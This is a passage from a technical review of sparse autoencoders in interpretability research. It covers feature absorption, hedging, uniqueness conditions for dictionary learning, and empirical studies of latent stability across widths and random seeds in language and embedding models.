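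A second latent removed the mixing for both kinds of correlation, even at the weak penalty. In the hierarchical case, it leads to absorption instead.

Hedging, unlike absorption, gives the encoder and decoder nearly the same mixture of features. A lone latent has no other latent to correct for, so its best activation depends on the projection of the input onto its decoder direction. The parent's encoder gains a positive component of the child in hedging and a negative one in absorption, while its decoder direction changes only in hedging. Tying the encoder to the decoder therefore prevents the absorption pattern but not the hedging pattern, which explains why the tied autoencoders in *Broken Latents* still mixed features when they had too few latents.

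Widening the dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Nested dictionaries hedge as narrow ones do, because they also have to reconstruct the input with only their first few latents.

### Too few or too many active latents

An autoencoder can have a latent for every feature and still be unable to use enough of them at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this with batch TopK autoencoders. Their smaller toy model had five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other features, which were uncorrelated with one another.

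With an average of 2 active latents, the autoencoder learned all five features. With an average of 1.8, training started from the correct solution but moved away from it. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0 but no component of one another's features. The feature 0 component was negative when the correlation was −0.4 and absent when there was no correlation. Stronger correlations and fewer active latents both increased the mixing, and below an average of 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

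The paper first considers the simplest case, with two features, two tied latents without biases, and at most one active latent per input. It proves that the atomic basis does not minimize the squared error if the features ever occur together. When the features have equal strengths and the second latent stays at d2, the first latent has to cover inputs with feature 1 alone and inputs with both. Its best angle satisfies tan 2θ = 2p11/p10, as in hedging. For French text and cooking, the French latent would turn 13 degrees toward cooking, even though cooking has its own latent. A second theorem states that the atomic basis is not even a local minimum when the limit on active latents is too low, so gradient descent would leave it.

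The first theorem requires only that the features sometimes occur together. Independent features also do, yet the uncorrelated run showed no mixing. Biases may explain the difference. The theorem assumes there are no biases, but a trained autoencoder can use its decoder bias to supply the average amount of an unrelated feature, as in the independent hedging run.

A larger toy model had 50 features with random correlations, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

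A budget of 18 also led to mixing, although many latents remained correct. With a budget of 5, every latent was affected. The algebra of mixing suggests why the two cases differ. Spare slots allow dictionaries that add one code to another, which can activate more latents than the atomic basis but reconstruct no better. Mixing therefore doesn't lower the loss when there are spare slots, but it does when the budget is too small.

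Narrow dictionaries can have both problems. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with only 25 latents on the same 50 features, the latents were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Even then, some of the remaining features leaked into the latents, because no choice of L0 can make up for missing latents.

### When one shared direction replaces several children

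In HiPACE, Zhang and colleagues calculate how large an L0 penalty must be before one latent for a general direction gives a lower loss than separate latents for its children. Each child in a family has the direction v + αr_i, where v is a unit vector shared by the family and r_i is a unit vector specific to that child. The vector v and all the r_i are perpendicular to one another. In a family of fruits, v would represent "fruit", and α would measure how much an apple differs from that shared direction.

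Suppose k children are active, so that

x = kv + α(r_1 + … + r_k).

A dictionary with one latent per child reconstructs x exactly, at a cost of λk. A dictionary with only the shared direction v uses one latent at strength k. Its sparsity cost is λ, but it loses the k specific parts, which adds α²k of squared error. The shared direction is cheaper when λ + α²k < λk, or

λ > α²k/(k − 1).

The threshold is 2α² with two active children and 1.5α² with three, and it approaches α² as the number of active children grows. With only one active child, the shared direction is never better, because both dictionaries use one latent and only the child's own latent reconstructs the input exactly.

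Zhang and colleagues checked the threshold on 30 combinations of family size and α² and found agreement within 15% on all of them. That check compares the same two dictionaries on simulated data, so it mainly tests whether a typical value of k can replace a varying one. In a harder test, trained TopK autoencoders switched between the two strategies close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, they kept a latent for the shared direction alongside latents for the specific parts.

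Crossing this threshold differs from absorption as defined here, which lowers the L1-penalized loss at any positive λ. The dictionary with one latent per child is already fully absorbed, since every child's direction contains v and no separate latent represents the parent. Crossing the threshold replaces it with one that keeps only the parent. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish their threshold from the gaps in coverage that Chanin and colleagues measure.

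### Mixing that comes from the optimizer

In the cases so far, mixing lowered the loss or at least did not raise it, but training can also leave features mixed when a better dictionary is available. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two autoencoders on their 50-feature data, both ending at the correct budget of 11. One started at a budget of 20 and learned the correct features. The other started at 2, increased gradually to 11 over 25,000 steps, and trained for 5,000 more at 11, but many of its latents were still wrong. The early mixtures seem to have left it stuck in a local minimum.

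Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, found a similar trap in an older kind of algorithm. The algorithm starts from a random dictionary and repeats two steps. First, it selects the few directions that best match each signal. Then it updates each direction by taking the signals for which that direction was selected and averaging the part of each signal that the other selected directions leave unexplained.

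The test data came from 48 known directions in 32 dimensions, with two active in each signal and a little noise. Over ten random starts, the algorithm recovered 46 directions four times and 44 directions six times. For every two missing directions, the learned dictionary contained one direction that was the sum or difference of the two, in equal parts, and a duplicate of a direction it had already recovered.

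Schnass sketches a proof that this arrangement is stable. Suppose two learned directions both equal feature A, and a third points along B + C. Signals that contain A keep pulling both copies toward A. Signals that contain B without C are assigned to the third direction and pull it toward B, while signals that contain C without B pull it equally strongly toward C, so it stays at B + C. The duplicate of A does not move toward B or C because it matches A much better than either.

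Frequent co-occurrence does not contribute to this. Each pair of directions appeared together in only about one signal in 1,128, so a composed direction for the pair gave almost no benefit, while the signals with B or C alone had a large error. The correct dictionary would have fitted the data better. When Schnass replaced duplicates with new directions derived from the unexplained part of the signals, the algorithm recovered the full dictionary in every synthetic test.

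The proof does not carry over directly to sparse autoencoders, because the coefficients in this model have random signs and the algorithm is not gradient descent. But the balance of pulls does not obviously depend on negative coefficients, since B alone and C alone would pull a shared latent in the same way if all codes were nonnegative. So a latent that represents a sum of two features is not enough evidence that they often occur together, or that the training objective favours their sum.

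## Which patterns of co-occurrence leave only the atomic basis

When a dictionary may have negative entries, we can add one latent's code to another's on any data, so no pattern of co-occurrence is enough by itself to make the atomic basis unique. A uniqueness result needs both a condition on the data and a criterion for choosing among the dictionaries that reconstruct it. The known results differ mainly in whether they require each feature to occur alone and whether they hold when features form a hierarchy.

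### Features that occur alone

The simplest condition is separability, which requires each feature to appear alone in at least one input. In *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) note that remote sensing researchers describe the same condition in terms of pure pixels, each showing a single material, and topic modellers in terms of anchor words, each belonging to a single topic.

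The baseline result shows that separability and either sparsity penalty together select the atomic basis. Gillis and Rajkó describe a case that needs no penalty, in which the dictionary is also nonnegative and each direction has a coordinate where only that direction is positive. A hierarchy is not separable, because the child never occurs without its parent.

A weaker condition concerns each feature's support, the set of inputs on which it is active. *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing* (Gillis, 2012) shows that an ordinary nonnegative factorization can be unique only if no feature's support lies inside another's. When one support does lie inside another, the subtraction that produces absorption gives a second factorization without negative entries. At the largest possible δ, the two factorizations differ in which features are active on at least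 one input.

A hierarchy always has nested supports, so in a finite data set the signs of the codes and directions are never enough to identify its atomic basis.

Data without nested supports can still be ambiguous. Suppose three features occur only in pairs, always at strength 1. Each feature is sometimes active without any given other one, so no support lies inside another. The codes (z1 + z2 − z3)/2, (z1 + z3 − z2)/2 and (z2 + z3 − z1)/2 are also nonnegative, and their directions are d1 + d2, d1 + d3 and d2 + d3. Each input activates only one of these latents, which represents the whole pair. If the feature directions are perpendicular unit vectors and the new directions are rescaled to unit length, the code's L0 norm falls from 2 to 1 and its L1 norm from 2 to √2.

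### Sufficiently scattered codes and the smallest volume

Features that occur only in pairs can still have a unique atomic basis if their strengths are unequal enough. We can see why with three features. Dividing each code by the sum of its entries makes it a point in a triangle. Each corner represents a single feature, and each side represents inputs on which one feature is off.

Separable codes reach all three corners. Codes are sufficiently scattered if the polygon they span contains the circle inscribed in the triangle, which touches each side at its midpoint. For n features, the data cone has to contain every nonnegative vector z that satisfies

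z1 + … + zn ≥ √(n − 1) · ‖z‖.

A second requirement excludes borderline cases by allowing the edge of the data cone to touch this round cone only at those points on the sides. Barbarino and colleagues note that the condition requires every feature to be off on at least n − 1 inputs, so a feature that is always on violates it.

The criterion that goes with this condition is the smallest-volume rule of Fu and colleagues, which first scales every latent to the same total activation. Their proof that it selects the atomic basis when the scaled codes are sufficiently scattered assumes nothing about the feature directions except linear independence:

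1. A rival dictionary has the codes MZ, and because of the scaling, each row m of M adds up to 1.
2. Each row also lies in the dual of the data cone. The data cone contains the round cone, so its dual lies inside the round cone's dual, where every vector satisfies ‖m‖ ≤ m1 + … + mn. No row is therefore longer than 1.
3. The determinant of M is at most the product of the lengths of its rows, so it is at most 1 in absolute value.
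4. The rival's volume equals the atomic volume divided by |det M|, so it cannot be smaller. If the two are equal, the second requirement forces M to be a permutation.

With two features, the condition is no weaker than separability. The inequality becomes z1 + z2 ≥ ‖z‖, which holds for every nonnegative code, so the data cone has to fill the whole quadrant.

With three features, the requirement is weaker. Suppose every input contains exactly two of them, one at strength 1 and the other at strength a, and all six arrangements of (1, a, 0) are equally common. In the triangle, the six points form a hexagon, which is the triangle with its corners cut off along the lines where one feature has a share 1/(1 + a) of the total. The inscribed circle extends to a share of 2/3, so the hexagon contains the circle without touching it at the cuts exactly when 1/(1 + a) > 2/3, or a < 1/2. The volume criterion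 then leaves only the atomic basis, even though no feature ever occurs alone.

We can check the threshold against a rival basis whose three codes are proportional to z2 + z3 − az1, z1 + z3 − az2 and z1 + z2 − az3. The table assumes perpendicular unit directions.

| a | Rival's volume relative to the atomic basis | L1 cost, atomic | L1 cost, rival | L0 cost, atomic | L0 cost, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
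| 0.25 | 1.96 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 1.75 | 1.44 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |

The L0 cost can't distinguish the two dictionaries until a reaches 1, where the rival becomes the dictionary of pairs. The ranking of the two dictionaries by L1 cost reverses at the same value of a as their ranking by volume, because the two measures are related. The L1 cost is the sum of each latent's average activation times the length of its direction. A sum of n positive numbers is at least n times the nth root of their product, and here the product is at least the scaled volume. If the feature directions are perpendicular and all features contribute equally to the cost, both inequalities are equalities for the atomic basis. In that case, the atomic basis is also the unique minimum of the L1 cost if the codes are sufficiently scattered,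 there are no spare latents, and reconstruction is exact.

A hierarchy breaks the condition for any number of features. The round cone touches the side where the parent is off, and at the point of contact all the other features are equally active. The data cone reaches that point only if the child sometimes occurs without the parent, or if the parent can be arbitrarily weak relative to the child.

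The volume criterion then favours absorption, as it did for "short". Let s1 be the parent's average activation and s2 the child's. Subtracting δ times the child's code from the parent's leaves the unscaled volume unchanged but lowers the parent latent's average to s1 − δs2. After rescaling, the volume is smaller by the factor

1 − δs2/s1.

The volume therefore keeps falling until δ reaches the largest value the data allow. This holds for any angle between the two directions, whereas the L1 reduction from absorption shrinks as the angle narrows.

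Even very small errors in the data can move the smallest-volume solution far from the true one if the codes are only just sufficiently scattered, according to an earlier proof that Barbarino and colleagues cite. They prove that the solution is stable under a stricter condition, which replaces √(n − 1) in the inequality with a smaller number p. At p = 1 the condition is separability. In the example with three features, the smallest p that the data satisfy falls from √2 to 1 as a falls from 1/2 to 0, so the margin for error grows as the weaker feature shrinks. Their theorem assumes that the entries of each code add up to 1, which is not true of an autoencoder's codes. Gillis and Rajkó note that checking the scattering condition is NP-hard in general, so it is also hard to find out whether real data satisfy it.

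### Tight scattering

Sufficient scattering guarantees the atomic basis under the volume criterion, but a data set that fails the test might still have a unique solution. Dorrell and colleagues prove a theorem that works in both directions, for a different criterion. Their network computes z = W_in x + b_in without a ReLU, must keep z nonnegative on every input, and must reconstruct x exactly. Among the networks that do this, they choose the one that minimizes

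average of ‖z‖² + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²),

where W_in and W_out are the encoder and decoder weights. Each latent of the best network depends on at most one feature, and every feature has a latent, if and only if the codes are tightly scattered.

Tight scattering compares the data with an ellipse centred on the average code. Let G be the matrix of dot products between the feature directions and Σ the covariance matrix of the codes. The matrix

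F = λQGQ − λG⁻¹ − Σ

defines the ellipse as the set of points with yᵀF⁻¹y = 1, where y is the distance from the average code. Q is a diagonal matrix whose entries make the ellipse extend exactly as far along each axis as the feature's lowest value lies below its average. The ellipse therefore touches the wall where feature 1 is off, the wall where feature 2 is off, and so on. The smallest convex region that contains all the codes must also contain the ellipse, and the two boundaries may touch only at points like these.

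If the directions are perpendicular, the off-diagonal entries of F are just the covariances with their signs reversed. Take two features that are either off or at strength 1, each active on at most half of the inputs. The ellipse then touches the wall where feature 1 is off at the point where feature 2 has a strength equal to

p11/(p11 + p10),

the probability that feature 2 is active when feature 1 is. For French text and cooking, this is 0.2. Inputs without French include cooking texts, at strength 1, and texts with neither feature, at strength 0, so 0.2 lies within the range of the data. The matching value on the other wall is 0.5, which also lies within range, and the network recovers both features. For "starts with S" and "short", the value is again 0.2, but when "starts with S" is off, "short" is always 0. The hierarchy fails the test.

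Directions that are not perpendicular tilt the ellipse, and we can work out the effect when λ is very small. The network can rescale each latent freely, so it chooses the cheapest scale. The cost is then proportional to the sum, over latents, of the root-mean-square activation times the length of the decoder direction. Write p1 = p11 + p10 and p2 = p11 + p01 for the overall rates of the two features. Adding β times the second code to the first raises the first latent's root-mean-square activation by about βp11/√p1. It also shortens the second direction by about β cos θ, which saves √p2 · β cos θ. The mixture is therefore cheaper than the atomic basis if

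cos θ > p11/√(p1p2).

For French text and cooking, the limit is 0.32. If their directions have a cosine of 0.5, this network mixes them even though each feature occurs alone, whereas minimizing the L1 penalty would select the atomic basis at any angle. The results differ because, when the mixed latent activates weakly on an input where it used to be inactive, the L1 penalty rises in proportion to the activation, but the squared penalty rises with its square, which is negligible for small β.

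If the directions point partly away from each other, subtracting codes can lower the loss instead. An affine encoder can use its bias to add the constant that keeps the result nonnegative. For French text and cooking, this mixture has a lower loss than the atomic basis when the cosine is below −p01/√(p1p2), or −0.32. For a parent and child, there is no range of cosines over which the atomic basis is optimal. Subtracting their codes needs no constant, so it lowers the loss at every cosine below p11/√(p1p2), and adding them lowers it at every cosine above. For "short", the atomic basis could be optimal only at a cosine of exactly 0.45.

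Sparse autoencoders have a ReLU and don't usually have these squared penalties on activations and weights. The theorem allows spare latents, but it assumes there is no ReLU, and without one a latent cannot activate only when two features occur together. The theorem therefore does not contradict the finding that an L1 penalty favors composed latents.

### More features than dimensions

Tight scattering and volume minimization both require linearly independent feature directions. When there are more latents than dimensions, every dictionary has zero volume, so volume can't be used to rank dictionaries.

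Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents instead. Their atomic dictionary has M directions and uses at most K of them on any input. They call a rival efficient in any of these cases:

- It also has M directions and uses at most K at a time.
- It always uses fewer than K at a time, whatever its size.
- It has fewer than M directions and always uses fewer than 2K at a time.

They prove in Theorem 1 that if the codes are rich, the atomic dictionary is the only efficient dictionary that reconstructs every input exactly. Codes are rich if every set of K features occurs together and the strengths within each set vary too freely to fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. The atomic dictionary and any alternative must also satisfy the inequality ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ from the discussion of mixing, which prevents one input from having two sparse codes.

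The reason is easiest to see for a rival that uses at most K latents at a time. A set S of K features produces activation vectors that fill a K-dimensional subspace. The rival has only finitely many sets of latents to cover these vectors, so by richness a single set of K latents must span the whole subspace. If another set of K features shares only feature i with S, the two subspaces meet in the line through d_i. This is possible only if the two matching sets of latents share a latent that points along that line. Repeating this for every feature recovers the whole dictionary. The case of smaller rivals is harder, and Peng and colleagues handle it by matching each atomic direction to a different direction in the rival.

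The theorem does not require any feature to occur alone, and its only criterion is the limit on active latents. This limit applies to the largest number active on any input, so the theorem does not rule out another dictionary with a lower average. Richness is also hard to satisfy, because a dictionary of 4,096 features with 40 active at a time has more than 10⁹⁶ sets of 40. Many of these could never occur, since a word can't begin with both S and T. Richness fails in a hierarchy because no set can contain the child without the parent. The conclusion also fails, since adding the child's code to the parent's gives another dictionary of the same size with the same number of active latents.

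The coloured shapes show why strengths have to vary. The dictionary with one latent for each combination uses one active latent per input instead of two, so it counts as efficient. Theorem 1 would rule it out if the codes were rich, but they are not. When strengths are fixed, every blue square has the same code, a single point in the plane of "blue" and "square", and one latent can represent that point.

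Even if the strengths varied, the data would not be rich, because no input is both blue and red. Nelson and colleagues use a weaker assumption that these data would satisfy. For every feature, some pair of inputs must share only that feature, as a blue square and a blue circle share only "blue". For any two features, there must also be two inputs that share no features, one with the first feature and the other with the second. A blue circle and a red square, for example, share nothing.

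Nelson and colleagues say the assumption means that no two features always occur together, but the formal version also excludes hierarchies. Any two inputs that contain "short" also share "starts with S", so this hierarchy violates the formal version even though the parent, "starts with S", often occurs without "short".

### Recovering the most common features

If a dictionary has fewer directions than the network has features, it cannot contain them all. In Theorem 2, Peng and colleagues prove which ones it will contain. They assume that exactly K features are active on each input and that the density of their strengths stays between two positive bounds. They also assume that, for any two features, the probability that the second is off when the first is on is at least some fixed positive value. This allows correlated features but excludes a child feature that is active only when its parent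 is.

Suppose a dictionary of size m, with at most K latents active at once, has squared reconstruction error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Let T(m) be the sum of the activation probabilities of all features except the m most common. The dictionary then recovers every feature whose activation probability is at least C·T(m), both in direction and in the inputs on which it fires. The constant C depends on how close a match we require but not on m.

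If the ith most common feature has a probability proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered is proportional to √m, so with a dictionary 100 times as large, 10 times as many are guaranteed. Autoencoders recovered a much larger share in simulations by Peng and colleagues, which suggests that the bound is loose. The theorem is compatible with hedging because it guarantees only an approximate match, and only for features that are common compared with everything the dictionary leaves out.

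Theorem 3, the result for hierarchies from the discussion of absorption, guarantees when the latents fire but not their directions. Its features come in families of one parent and two children, and the parent and exactly one child are active whenever the family is. The guarantee covers a family if its parent's probability is at least C times the combined probability of all but the m/3 most common families.

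Peng and colleagues illustrate what happens to such a family, "pet" with the children "dog" and "cat", as its share of the dictionary grows:

- With one latent, the best direction is "pet" plus a little of "dog" and "cat", and the latent fires for the whole family.
- With two latents, the best directions are "pet" plus "dog" and "pet" plus "cat". No latent fires for every pet.
- With three latents, the parent and both children can each have their own, up to the addition of codes.

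On this account, a general feature that disappears in a medium-sized dictionary should return in a larger one. This prediction requires the strengths to vary, as the theorem assumes. If their ratios were fixed, two latents would already reconstruct the family perfectly, so a third would bring no benefit.

### A stable dictionary without stable codes

Nelson and colleagues construct an example to prove that encoders with the same dictionary can activate different latents. Two of the dictionary's directions are perpendicular, and two more lie between them in the same plane. Each pair spans the plane, so an encoder can use either pair with equal accuracy and the same number of active latents.

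Their proof allows negative codes, but a standard autoencoder's codes are nonnegative, which removes some of the ambiguity. A point close to one of the perpendicular directions lies outside the wedge formed by the inner pair, so the inner pair can represent it only with a negative coefficient. Inside the wedge, both pairs can represent a point with nonnegative coefficients. An L1 penalty would favor the inner pair there because its coefficients have a smaller sum, but a TopK autoencoder would not favor either pair.

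Nelson and colleagues also prove a positive result. Two autoencoders learn nearly the same directions and codes, up to order and sign, if both satisfy the following:

- Their codes meet the co-occurrence assumption above.
- For each set of latents that fires together, the strengths fill a region of positive volume.
- The directions used by any two inputs, taken together, are close enough to perpendicular.
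- The reconstruction error is small on every input.

After the paper was accepted for publication, a formalization of the proof in the Lean proof assistant showed that the original assumption about strengths was too weak, and the researchers had to replace it with a stricter one. Like the theorem of Peng and colleagues, the corrected version excludes the fixed-strength shapes.

With 40 active latents and inputs of length 1, the formula in the proof requires an error below 0.02 even in the most favourable case. The TopK autoencoder that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166, or a typical error of about 0.41. The theorem therefore identifies what helps stability but does not guarantee it for that autoencoder.

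To measure stability, the researchers trained each kind of autoencoder several times with different random seeds and matched the latents between each pair of runs. They then compared the matched directions and calculated the overlap between the active latents, which is the number active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one.

| Data | Autoencoder | Cosine between matched directions | Overlap of active latents |
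|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic | TopK with negative codes allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic | Negative codes, near-perpendicular directions encouraged, five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK with negative codes allowed | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-160M | Negative codes, near-perpendicular directions encouraged, five-step encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 |

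The synthetic data came from 4,096 random directions with coefficients of both signs, which puts the standard TopK autoencoder at a disadvantage because it needs two latents for each direction. The gap between directions and codes is clearest in the second row, where the directions nearly agreed but only about half of the active latents did. Replacing the encoder with a search that picks one direction at a time, while keeping the same dictionaries, raised the overlap in active latents to 0.91. The instability therefore came mainly from the encoder, which has to find the code in a single step.

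On Pythia-160M, the same search gave less stable codes than the trained encoder. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of any version but was slightly less stable than plain TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training is the main remaining obstacle, but think 4,096 directions may also be too few for the model's activations.

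## What autoencoders trained on language models show

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers test latents against properties they can label independently or compare dictionaries with one another.

### The "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption using the first letter of a word, which is easy to label. They studied Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, and used the autoencoders for the 2B model with roughly 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Each prompt contained a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and they recorded the activation vector at that word.

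For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activation vectors and picked the latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. No autoencoder's latents classified the words as well as the probes did. In autoencoders with few active latents, the letter latents rarely fired on wrong words but missed many right ones. When many latents were active, the letter latents caught most of the right words but also fired on wrong ones.

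One layer 3 autoencoder has about 59 active latents per token. Its latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. This resembles the earlier case of a child five times as strong as its parent, where a δ of 0.2 was enough for full absorption and left the encoder and decoder almost aligned. A search for mismatched encoders and decoders would probably have missed latent 1085.

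To check whether the model uses this component, the researchers set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the other letters. They kept the autoencoder's reconstruction error in the computation so that inserting the autoencoder did not itself change the output. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered the relative score by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085's decoder direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model's information that "short" starts with S therefore passed through the absorbed component.

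The researchers tried to change the letter that the model would name by zeroing the latent for the true letter and activating the latent for another. This worked best in layers 7 to 9, but it completely changed the answer for some words and had no effect on others. Absorption may also explain this uneven result, because zeroing a letter latent that is already inactive on a word cannot remove the letter.

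### How often absorption occurs

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a measurement, the absorption rate, which they calculate for each letter as follows:

1. Find the main latents for the letter, including any that result from an ordinary split such as upper and lower case.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. Estimate how much zeroing each active latent would lower the relative score for the correct letter.
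4. Count the word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. In the running example, 5 of every 25 inputs that start with S are "short", so full absorption would give a rate of 20%.

In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate was higher in wider autoencoders and in those with fewer active latents. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 35%. The researchers also found absorption in L1 autoencoders they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B. The rate varied widely between letters.

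These figures are probably too low, because a word counts only if the main latents don't fire at all. In the toy run with varying strengths, the child's latent carried 0.78 of the parent's direction while the parent's latent still fired at 0.22, so the rate would have been zero on those inputs. The definition also excludes words for which two or more latents share the absorbed direction. The definition stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer, so changes at the word's position have little effect.

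Shi and colleagues point out that the rate could also err in the other direction, because it depends on three thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and nobody has estimated how often it counts a word wrongly. Chanin and colleagues report that a wide range of thresholds would work about equally well. The choice of task is another limit. Every word with its own latent is a potential child of its first letter, so spelling offers far more opportunities for absorption than most concepts would.

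Later measurements show the same trend. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* applied the test to ReLU and TopK autoencoders of three widths and found that absorption, averaged over the 26 letters, was higher in wider and sparser ones. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) reports high absorption scores at low L0 on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders.

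*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts in GPT-2. It also counts partial absorption, using a fractional measure of how much of the probe direction other latents supply when the main latents supply too little.

Small differences between autoencoders are less reliable than these trends. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin repeated SAEBench's quality measurements on the same autoencoder with different random seeds and found that the results varied more than researchers had assumed.

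### Splitting the "Einstein" latent

Leask and colleagues looked for composed latents without choosing the features in advance. They trained eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. If the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction improves, the added latent supplies information that was missing. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller autoencoder already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

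Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted the latents by direction. They classed a latent as new if its cosine with every direction in the smaller GPT-2 dictionary was below 0.7. Shi and colleagues report that adding all the new latents reduced the squared error by about 10%. The other latents had close relatives in the smaller dictionary, and replacing those relatives with them lowered the average number of active latents. Some of the replacements were narrower versions of a single latent in the smaller dictionary, but others were close to several, as a composed latent would be.

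The 0.7 cut-off works for pairs but not for larger combinations. The sum of two perpendicular directions of equal length has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them. A sum of three has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so a latent that combined three familiar features would count as new.

The researchers also trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first, which was a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It split the direction of an "Einstein" latent into parts that the researchers labelled "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. A blog post on the same work, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, also lists astronomy, energy and "starts with E" as parts.

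Several of these parts point to absorption rather than composition. The name "Einstein" starts with E and refers to a scientist, so "starts with E" and "scientist" are both parents of "Einstein". A composed latent that combined only "scientist" and "Germany" would fire for every German scientist, not just Einstein.

The meta-SAE explained about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest might include a direction specific to each latent, such as one for Einstein alone, which absorption would leave in place. It might also be reconstruction error from using a small dictionary. Shi and colleagues add that the method reconstructs decoder weights but doesn't test whether the language model uses the parts it finds. A meta-SAE is also a sparse autoencoder, so its dictionary is open to the same ambiguity.

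### Agreement between random seeds

Two autoencoders with the same width and training data can still differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. In autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents had a counterpart in the other run. TopK autoencoders agreed less across seeds than L1 autoencoders, even at the same level of sparsity.

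Other researchers found far more agreement in narrower dictionaries. The table combines their results with those of Peng and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that handles images as well as text.

| Study | Model | Latents | Share with a counterpart under another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 512 | 91.8% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 3,072 | 94% |
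| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the models and matching rules differ. Within Gemini Embedding 2, however, the share of latents that match falls as the dictionary gets wider, while the number that match rises from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856. Wider dictionaries therefore contain more reproducible directions, but the number of directions that do not reproduce grows even faster.

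In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined the latents that change between runs. These latents contributed little to reconstruction or to the language model's predictions, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Their individual directions changed, but together they spanned low-dimensional subspaces that reappeared across runs. We would expect this if the runs had mixed the same features differently, since a mixing matrix replaces a group of directions with others that span the same space.

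### Directions that persist in larger dictionaries

Peng and colleagues published the most extensive comparison across widths in October 2026. They used two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK autoencoders with nine widths, doubling from 512 to 131,072. They allowed 32 active latents at widths up to 4,096, 64 at widths from 8,192 to 32,768, and 128 at the two largest widths.

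Their theory of how dictionaries recover the most common features predicts that many directions in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. They called a direction persistent if it had a partner with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each larger dictionary, with no partner used twice. At width 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions were persistent. When they compared activations instead of directions, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%.

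The result did not depend entirely on their choice of sparsity. As a check, they retrained three of the smaller dictionaries with 128 active latents and compared them with the same larger dictionaries as before:

| Width | Original number of active latents | Gemini, original | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, original | Nemotron, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
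| 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

Persistence fell in five of the six comparisons. At width 512, a limit of 128 lets a quarter of the latents fire on each text, which permits dictionaries that add one latent's code to another's.

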